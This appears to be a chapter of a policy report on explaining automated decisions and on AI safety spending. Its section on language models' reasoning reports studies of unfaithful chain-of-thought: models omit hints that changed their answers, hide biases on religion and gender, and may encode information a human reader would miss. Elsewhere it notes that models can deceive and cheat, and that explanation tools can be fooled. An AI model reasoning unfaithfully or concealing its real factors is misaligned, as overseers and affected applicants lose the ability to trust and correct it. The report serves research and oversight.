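> We have declined your application for €12,000. An automated system made this decision for two main reasons. Your existing debts cost you €900 a month, which is 30% of your €3,000 income, and the Central Credit Register shows that you missed two credit card payments, in March and April 2026. We would have approved this application if your repayments had been €600 a month and you had missed no payments. One of these changes alone would not have been enough. Missed payments stop counting after 12 months, but we can't promise to approve a later application because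 our criteria may change. If any of this is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can reply to this letter. A member of staff will reassess your application, and you can ask for a fuller explanation. The Money Advice and Budgeting Service offers free advice on debt.

| Requirement | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| EU: disclose that the assessment was automated | Met | Met |
| EU: explain the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision | Not met | Met |
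| EU: refer the person to debt advice, where relevant | Not met | Met |
| EU: explain the assessment on request | Refused in advance | Mostly met already; staff must be able to add detail |
| US: state the specific principal reasons, or how to request them | Not met | Met, if these were the real reasons |
| US: if a credit report contributed, name the agency and explain the rights to a free copy and to dispute it | Not met | A US version must add the rights |
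| US: include the standard notice against credit discrimination | Not met | A US version must add it |

EU law requires Marlow to give its reasons only if Byrne requests them, so the refusal letter doesn't have to contain them. Marlow should include them anyway, because it will need them for every applicant in the United States who asks, and many people won't know that they can ask.

The second draft could also be worse than the first. If Byrne was refused mainly because of her address, giving her two plausible reasons about debt would mislead her and break the rules in both places. Marlow therefore needs a reliable way to find out which factors determined the score, which is a separate technical problem.

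### Whether explanations help people

The clearest benefit is that people can find mistakes. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with the researchers' help. About one in five got a report corrected after disputing it, and about one in 20 moved into a better risk category. The study supports showing people their data, though its participants had more help than a refused borrower usually gets.

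Experts who assessed explanations for *The explanation dialogues* (2025) saw the same advantage in statements of what would have changed a result. One commented that "the consumer is empowered to verify that their data are entered correctly." They disagreed about whether such statements help people act, and one participant didn't find them useful for assessing discrimination. Such a statement wouldn't show Byrne whether Marlow treats women worse than men, because it covers only her own case. She would need results for many applicants, as in Pinnock's bias check.

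An explanation can occasionally reveal a bad reason for a decision. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) describes a user study with an invented applicant, Cora, who might learn that the bank would have rejected even a much smaller loan "because your Age is 57". Cora can't change her age, but she could show that explanation to a lawyer. The researchers asked people which feedback was most useful to the customer, so the study doesn't show whether the feedback would help a real customer get a loan.

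Advice on what to change can also mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that someone who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and fail again. The study used language models as readers, so it can't show how often this happens to people, but the reasoning applies to Byrne's case. If Marlow had mentioned only her debts, she could have paid them all off and still scored just 620.

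Górski is more pessimistic and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". He cites experiments in which lawyers struggled to understand the output of common explanation tools, and argues that companies should instead justify a decision with the facts of the case and the rules they applied. His objection is strong against a list of weights but weaker against Marlow's second letter, which already does some of what he asks.

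None of these studies followed refused applicants to see whether a better letter helped them get a loan, but Marlow could. It could randomly choose half its US letters and leave out the sentences about what would have changed the result, which Regulation B doesn't require. It could then count how many people in each group get a loan within a year. If the sentences raised the share who get a loan from 5% to 8%, 500 people in each group would be slightly too few to rule out chance, but 2,000 would be enough.

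## Producing explanations that match what the model did

Marlow's second letter to Byrne is better than the first only if her debts and missed payments actually lowered her score. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model did, whether or not it sounds convincing. A bank can get faithful explanations by using a model simple enough to read. Otherwise, it can use a more complex model and work out afterwards what drove each decision.

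### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Anyone can read the formula in Byrne's case and see how many points she lost for each factor. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such exact explanations with those that a separate method produces afterwards, which are approximations and may be wrong about how the model decided.

Banks have mostly kept to readable models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, became the standard by the 1990s and still is in regulated retail lending. But the paper also cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many small models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random borrower who defaults as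 riskier than a random borrower who repays. A gain of 4 points, for example from 76% to 80%, could save a large lender a lot of money.

Newer readable models have narrowed the gap. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, and g puts the prediction on a scale where the contributions add up. The curve for income might rise steeply up to €2,000 a month and then flatten, and anyone could see this on a chart. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced a model of this kind, the Explainable Boosting Machine, and compared it with XGBoost, a popular ensemble of decision trees. On five datasets, its AUC ranged from 0.6 points below XGBoost's to 4.6 points above. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven additive models against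 seven commonly used models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for data in rows and columns, such as loan applications.

Older simple models can still do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for logistic regression and single decision trees on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The better of the two trailed XGBoost by only 0.015 on some datasets, but by 0.19 on another. When Billa and colleagues tested readable models on 216 datasets, no method was reliably best at yes-or-no predictions, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in choosing one. Marlow therefore has to make the comparison on its own data.

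Financial regulators haven't ruled out complex models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that authorities may need to accept some loss of explainability in exchange for better performance, provided that banks manage the risks. It also cites international guidance that insurers should consider simpler models where the risk is high or the explanation tools are too limited.

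### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose Marlow chooses a complex model that scores applicants from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 40. Daniel Kerr earns €2,000 a month, pays €800 on his debts and scores 20. A typical applicant earns €3,000, pays €300 and scores 50. Feature attribution assigns part of the 30-point difference in scores to Kerr's income and the rest to his debt payments.

To do this, Marlow gives the model some of Kerr's data and fills in the rest from the typical applicant:

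| Data from Kerr | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Income only | 40 |
| Debt only | 45 |
| Income and debt | 20 |

Kerr's income takes off 10 points if Marlow adds it first (50 to 40), but 25 if it adds his debt first (45 to 20). The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

income: (−10 − 25) ÷ 2 = −17.5
debt: (−5 − 20) ÷ 2 = −12.5

Together they make up the 30-point fall. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

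φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the applicant's data for those inputs. The factorial term is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before i.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model with n inputs, the rule requires 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups per input, or about 537 million when n is 30, so a popular tool called SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that credit-scoring researchers increasingly combine SHAP with ensembles of trees because XGBoost's built-in importance scores don't show how an input influences a prediction.

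Shapley values are easy to misread. If Kerr reduced his debt payments to the typical level, he would score 40 and get the loan. From the Shapley value for debt, he might think he would gain only 12.5 points, leaving him at 32.5 and still below the pass mark. The value understates the gain because a low income and high debt together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley method assigns half of that extra reduction to income.

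### Local approximation and counterfactuals

LIME, another common tool, approximates the complex model near one applicant. It makes many slightly altered copies of Kerr's application, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the results. It chooses the formula g that minimizes

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where f(z) is the real model's score for a copy z, and w(z) is larger for copies closer to Kerr's application. LIME might find that each extra €100 of debt payments costs him 6 points. This holds only for applications much like his. Paying €500 less would add 30 points by LIME's formula but adds only 20 in the real model.

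A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the decision: "If you had been paying €300 a month on your debts instead of €800, you would have scored 40 and we would have approved your loan." This is the easiest of these explanations to verify, because Marlow can run the altered application through the model.

But there is usually more than one counterfactual. With a typical income and his actual debts, Kerr would have scored 45, so Marlow could also have told him to earn €1,000 more. Marlow should choose the change he is most likely to manage. A counterfactual doesn't show everything that counted against him, so it can't replace the list of main reasons that US law requires.

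### How these explanations go wrong

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often gave different explanations for the same prediction. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had met this problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. Two methods can disagree without either being faulty because they can measure different things, as Shapley values and LIME coefficients do. A company that runs several methods can therefore report only the least embarrassing explanation.

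*Correlated inputs.* Suppose a model uses only income and takes off 20 points for a low one. It also receives the applicant's postcode but ignores it. If the postcode happens to reveal income exactly, the Shapley values depend on how Marlow fills in a missing income:

| Missing incomes come from | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −20 | 0 |
| Applicants with the same postcode | −10 | −10 |

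The first row describes the model correctly. But filling in data from all applicants can create impossible people, such as someone who earns €1,000 a month and pays €3,000 on a mortgage. The model's training data includes no one like this, so its score for them means little.

SHAP can give different reasons for the same decision when it is run again. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it twice on the same model and the same refused loan applicant. The model was highly confident in its decision, but the first run gave the main reasons as loan size, existing credit lines and loan length, while the second gave savings, checking account status and credit history. Across several datasets, the researchers found that explanations often varied like this when SHAP drew a new sample of 100 past cases to fill in missing inputs.

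Marlow could get the same SHAP explanation every time by always using the same sample, but that wouldn't make the explanation more accurate. Summarizing the past cases into a few typical ones also reduced the variation, but the results could differ sharply from those based on all the data. Repeating the calculation is a better remedy, and it is practical. On one credit dataset, a single run for 9,000 applicants took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about 10 seconds per applicant.

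A dishonest company can hide a forbidden factor from the tools used to explain its model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes a disguised model whose only important input was race. Race disappeared from LIME's explanation and became much less prominent in SHAP's. A regulator therefore can't rely on explanations alone to clear a model of discrimination, and also needs a bias check like Pinnock's.

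### When a language model gives its own reasons

Pinnock's hiring software runs on Calder's language model, which can write a fluent explanation for every ranking. Many language models also write out their step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both the explanation and the chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the result.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to match what it did. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write the extra steps to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe its computation. Or its choice of words may carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice.

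To test whether a model invents justifications, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

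Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. In 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The lowest rate for any model was 39.7% and the highest 89.9%. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Share of changed answers where the reasoning mentioned it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
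| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the method. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 2025 figure, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. For Qwen3.5-27B, he got 68.3% with one way of judging the reasoning and 98.9% with another. A company therefore can't directly compare rates from different studies.

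The gap between the reasoning and the final answer matters more to Pinnock. A rejected job applicant normally sees only the answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning and never in the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair criticism of the scores, since any short explanation leaves something out. But the argument is less reassuring when the explanation omits a factor that an employer or a bank isn't allowed to consider.

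*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for such omissions using pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In a test with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if they belonged to a minority religion. When religion changed the decision, the model gave it as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In hiring, five of the seven models favored women without giving gender as a reason. Most of the unstated effects in hiring were 3 to 5 percentage points. These models are no longer the newest, but a company can use the same test on any model.

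There is also evidence in favor of models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Other AI models made these predictions with and without the explanation, and the researchers calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

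If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, it removes a fifth of the errors, which counts as a gain of 20%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models tested. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model, even a stronger one.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Self-explanations are therefore useful for studying a model's general behavior, but not reliable enough to send to an individual without further checks.

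OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and its tests suggested that the reasoning was less faithful in some situations. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically publish results on faithfulness in its safety reports. Davies and Bearman reviewed these disclosures and found that no leading developer reports tests covering all three problems.

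### What research on models' internal workings can offer a regulator

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behavior by tracing which of its internal parts produce it. This seems like ideal evidence for a regulator because it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. The AI Act doesn't specifically require it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) points out that the act requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output, but doesn't specify a method or make clear how much transparency is enough.

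Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts would file the same account of a model. He used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the simple task of completing a sentence with the right name. He searched for the circuit, the set of internal connections that performs the task, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published research. About half of the combinations identified a circuit, and he turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the AI Act.

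The two statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the total, placed the behavior mainly in the model's early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Even when every analyst used the same evaluation metric, the most influential setting, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Mahale proposes that a company should file such a statement only if at least 80% of reasonable analyses support it, and preferably 90% or 95%.

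The circuits did agree more than random ones of the same size, but the experiment covers only one small model and one task, an easier case than a hiring decision by a modern model. Published research also often leaves out information an auditor would need. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) reviewed ten papers and found that most didn't state the assumptions behind their claims about cause and effect.

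For now, internal evidence is most useful in support of other tests. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that language models penalized disabled candidates, and that training intended to improve the models' behavior had shifted their internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired. Together, the two findings make a stronger case than either alone. Internal detectors like those in OpenAI's monitoring system can also provide good evidence, because an auditor can measure how many known cases they catch without a full theory of how the model works.

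Outside evaluators also need access to the model's internals, which they often don't get. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) describes a gap between what laws presume can be verified and what evaluators can check with the access they have. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), companies whose AI agents take many steps are expected to rely on records of inputs, actions, approvals and results rather than on the model's stated reasoning. Those records can show what the agent did and who allowed it, but not why it acted.

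### Choosing a method and testing it

Marlow could use this procedure for its credit model:

1. **Try a readable model first.** Train an additive model and a complex one on the same data, and compare them on applicants neither has seen. If the readable model is within a limit set in advance, such as one point of AUC, use it and take the reasons directly from its curves.
2. **Match the method to the question.** If only the complex model is good enough, use Shapley values for the main reasons and a counterfactual for what would have changed the result. Decide in advance how to fill in missing inputs, and treat closely correlated ones, such as income and postcode, as a group.
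3. **Repeat the explanation.** Run SHAP ten times for each refused applicant, with a new sample of past cases each time. Accept a reason only if it is among the main ones in at least nine runs. If too few reasons pass, use larger samples.
4. **Change the stated reasons.** For 500 refused applications, set the main reason to a typical value and score the application again. Then do the same with an input chosen at random. If the main reason doesn't usually move the score more, the method is not finding what matters. Some inputs matter only in combination, so change pairs as well.
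5. **Plant a known cause.** Build a test copy of the model that refuses everyone from one postcode, and see whether the explanations name the postcode. Arcuschin and colleagues checked their own method in a similar way, and it caught 85% of the biases they had hidden.
6. **Start again after every change to the model.** Before sending any letter with a counterfactual, also run the altered application through the version that made the decision.

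Pinnock needs a different test for the reasons its language model gives. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its behavior changes as its stated reasoning implies. Pinnock should also change factors that the model doesn't mention. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) explains that no single measure of faithfulness is authoritative, because nobody knows the model's true reasoning.

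Suppose Pinnock submits 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the name and pronouns. In 35 pairs the software shortlists only the woman, and in 10 only the man. Language models can give different answers to the same input, a problem that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says tests of faithfulness should allow for. But random variation should favor each sex about equally often. Pinnock can check whether it explains the difference by calculating

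z = (35 − 10) ÷ √(35 + 10) ≈ 3.7.

A value above 1.96 would rarely occur by chance, so the software is very probably responding to sex. Pinnock then reads the model's reasons in the 45 pairs. If hardly any mention sex, Pinnock has a bias to fix and can't send those reasons to applicants.

In that case, Pinnock could use the language model only to extract facts from each CV, such as years of experience and qualifications. A readable formula would then rank the applicants. The model might still misread a CV, but a rejected applicant could see which facts the formula had used and point out any that were wrong.

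## What companies spend on safety research now

Marlow can test its loan explanations in a few weeks, but nobody yet knows how to reliably determine a frontier model's motives from its internal workings or train it never to deceive its developers. Safety research addresses these problems, but most AI companies don't publish what they spend on it, and the available estimates measure different things.

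A company can measure its safety research by dollars, staff, compute or publications. Suppose a company has 40 people writing threat models and four people training hundreds of small models to see which ones learn to deceive. The first team is ten times larger, but the second may use a thousand times as much compute.

Some work also serves both safety and sales. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment researchers trained language models to follow instructions by rewarding the answers that people preferred. The models produced less harmful text and became much more useful to customers. OpenAI used the same approach to build ChatGPT. The company could honestly have recorded the cost of this work as either safety research or product development.

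### A counting rule

One workable rule sorts work by what it produces and counts each dollar only once:

- **Research on severe risks** produces new knowledge about preventing catastrophic harm, and the knowledge is useful for more than one model.
- **Safety work on products** makes a particular model or product less likely to cause harm, mostly with known methods.
- **Legal compliance** produces the records, reports and audits that the law requires and that the company wouldn't otherwise pay for.

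If customers would pay for the work even if it made nothing safer, it doesn't count.

| Project | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calder looks for signs of deception in models' internal activity | Research on severe risks | The method could help with many models |
| Calder runs filters and monitors on Heron | Safety work on products | They protect one model |
| Calder trains Heron to follow instructions more closely | Not counted | Customers would pay for this anyway |
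| Calder pays its Illinois auditor | Legal compliance | The law requires the audit |
| Pinnock removes the scoring rule that counted against women | Safety work on products | It makes one product fairer |
| Pinnock writes up that change in its technical documentation | Legal compliance | The documentation is for the authorities |

The third row undercounts safety spending, since training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want. But if Calder could count all such training, its reported safety budget might grow several times over without any new work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, make a similar choice in a definition meant for limits on capability research. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI.

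A company can choose which classes to count when it advertises its safety spending. If Calder spends $150 million on severe risks, $600 million on product safety and $50 million on compliance, it can truthfully say that its safety spending is equal to 1.5% of its $10 billion research and development budget, counting only severe risks, or 8%, counting all three classes.

### Publications and staff

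Publications are the easiest thing for an outsider to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 on. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and the work counted as safety research if that probability rounded up to one. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

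The fall at Anthropic is weak evidence that the company does less safety research, because Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which the study left out. Companies also keep secret most of the research that improves their best models, which makes safety look like a larger part of their work than it is. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers the share of its research that counts as safety. The method also gives a one-week experiment the same weight as a three-year project.

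Staff numbers are closer to what a company pays for. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies. She counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column. That was about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI accounted for roughly 200 of the 373, and xAI for two or three.

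Mentat objects that the count leaves "safety" undefined. The count also leaves out people who work on safety part-time. If another 500 employees spent a fifth of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time staff and raise the share to about 4.3%. The estimate is good enough to show that full-time safety staff are a small minority, but not to rank the companies.

### Compute and money

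Outsiders know a fair amount about how much compute AI companies have, but little about what they use it for. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI calculated this from the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million, so the total is probably about right. Google DeepMind's compute is harder to estimate because Epoch AI can't cleanly separate its frontier research from work for Google's main business.

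Epoch AI divides company spending into research and development compute, other compute, staff, and everything else, with no separate category for safety. For Anthropic, it can't separate staff spending from the rest.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, proposes that AI developers report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own use. Safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI took about 12%.

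The economist Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the 6% is based on best-effort labels for a single week. If Anthropic started a large training run the next week and doubled the compute for its other research, the safety share would drop to about 3% even though the safety work hadn't changed.

Anthropic's stock-market filing allows a rough conversion into dollars. By Gan's reading of the accounts, serving paying customers took at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 73% in that half-year therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research and development took 50% to 73% of this, and the July week was typical, safety work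 received between

$10 billion × 0.50 × 0.06 = $300 million

and

$10 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $440 million

in the quarter, or about 3% to 4.4% of all compute spending. The true amount could lie outside this range, since the accounts don't show how much went to free users. Salaries would come on top.

Anthropic may not know exactly how much it spends on safety research. Gan quotes its statement to investors that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload." Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, but that purpose doesn't specify an amount for safety research.

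A company also has reasons to overstate its safety spending to some readers and understate it to others. The public may like to hear that safety is expensive, but investors may not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. The revenue it lost isn't spending, so a count of staff, compute or papers wouldn't include it.

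OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's 6%. In August, OpenAI estimated how much computing monitoring takes, but that is safety work on products, so the estimate is little help in judging how much research the company does.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to working out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It set up a Superalignment team for this work, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

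The words "to date" fixed OpenAI's pledge at a fifth of its 2023 compute, though people often remember it as a fifth of all the company's compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04, or about 2% of 1.9. The pledge was larger if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

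The schedule was just as unclear. OpenAI could have meant a fifth of those chips throughout the four years, or a fifth of one year's use spread over four years, which is a quarter as much. It could also have planned to use most of the compute in 2027, so nobody could have proved in 2024 that it had broken the pledge.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%. The report relied on about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, but Leike's public statement that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" supports their account.

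Leike moved to Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024) wrote that declining trust in OpenAI might be helping rivals attract researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who had left OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized".

OpenAI has continued to reorganize its safety staff. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), and disputes a report that it closed its preparedness team in July. Closing a team makes a spending pledge harder to check, because outsiders can no longer ask about that team's budget. It doesn't prove that spending fell, since the members may do the same work elsewhere in the company.

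### What a company would have to disclose

To let outsiders verify a claim about its safety spending, Calder would need to publish some of this information and show the rest to an auditor:

| What Calder discloses | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| Its definition of safety research, with examples, before the year begins | Classify a sample of projects independently and compare |
| Safety spending and total spending for the whole year, in dollars, compute and staff | Compare the totals with cloud bills, power use and payroll |
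| A record of every computing job and its purpose | Pick jobs at random, read the code and question the staff |
| Any change to the definition | Recalculate the previous year's figures |
| How much compute safety teams asked for and how much they got | Interview the teams in private |

The compute totals need as much checking as the safety figures. If Calder left a fifth of its compute out of the records, all of it capability research, a true safety share of 6% would appear as 7.5%. Calder also has to state which total it uses to calculate the share, such as research compute or all compute. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025. A safety budget fixed at 6% of research compute would have fallen from 4.5% to 3% of all compute spending.

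*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regular disclosures of this kind, verified by an independent auditor, as part of a plan to slow capability research. In its example, an AI company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% to serve customers, 4% for classifiers that protect its products and 4% for other research, including safety. Another 7% is idle.

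In the longer version of the proposal, by Dean and Larsen (2026), the company would log each job's chip-hours and details such as the chip type, user, model and data. They argue that companies could cheat the basic method, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points of total compute, the error could exceed the entire 4% for other research in their example. An audit could then show a fall in capability research from 64% to 20%, but not a rise in safety research from 4% to 6%.

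Compute records would also miss safety research that uses little compute. Westover and Sheffield treat low-compute work as negligible, which makes sense for limiting capability research. But someone who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's misbehavior uses almost no compute and may learn a lot, so Calder would have to report staff time too.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would monitor measures such as compute allocation. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to do this even if its rivals don't. The company has also promised to report every year on progress towards its public mission, starting with its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). If each report included a full-year safety share and those evaluators checked it, readers could see whether the July figure was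 typical.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess the controls. Gan notes that the accord doesn't set any amount of compute for safety research, so the auditors will have no spending commitment to verify.

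## How much companies should spend on safety research

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't set a minimum for spending on safety research, and neither does the EU's AI Act. Calder, the fictional frontier developer, could legally end all its research on severe risks, as long as it still did the testing and reporting that the laws require and hadn't promised the research in its safety framework.

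Several groups want companies to do more safety research. Their proposals are hard to compare because some set a share of the budget, others set a share of compute, and one would apply only after a warning sign.

### The proposals

The best-known figure, which Gan cites, is at least a third of AI research and development budgets for safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for it in the journal *Science* in 2024. Because the third includes ethical use, a company could count work on bias in hiring software alongside work on deceptive models. They noted that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, which supports spending more but doesn't show why a third is better than a fifth or a half.

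*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, proposes that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. At least 25% would go to safety research with published results or be donated to outside safety non-profits. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The main aim is to slow capability research, and the safety minimum puts some of the freed compute to good use. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5%, so that companies would do little harm if they used it all for capability work, and raise it once it produced results.

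The plan's 25% of compute for safety research is stricter than it looks next to Bengio's one-third. Both kinds of research together would get 30% of compute, so safety would get five-sixths of the compute used for research.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, would have companies move resources only when there is a specific danger. Its plan responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for ways to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP finds good evidence that companies are automating this research, but much less evidence about how far automation will speed up progress or what harm it will cause. The government would therefore set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research and give any company that crossed one incentives to move compute and staff to safety research, to society's defenses against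 AI-assisted attacks, or to wider use of existing AI. This plan diverts few resources if the danger never appears, but safety research that starts at the threshold may finish too late.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks for more time for safety research rather than a share of the budget. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a larger budget can't fully replace a slower pace, because some experiments can't begin without a suitable model to study.

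His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for a law, including audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but no minimum budget. On November 30, the day Anthropic's plans became public, PBS News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay of at least six weeks. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Karpf had already objected in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that the company winning the race shouldn't set its pace.

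| Proposal | Minimum for safety | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | A third of the research and development budget, including ethical use | Immediately |
| AI Futures Project | 25% of all compute, after a start at about 5% | Trials now; in full at the latest when AI can do all of a company's coding |
| IFP | No fixed share | After a company crosses a danger threshold |
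| Amodei | No fixed share | Slower progress now, with the time used for alignment |

### What avoiding a catastrophe is worth

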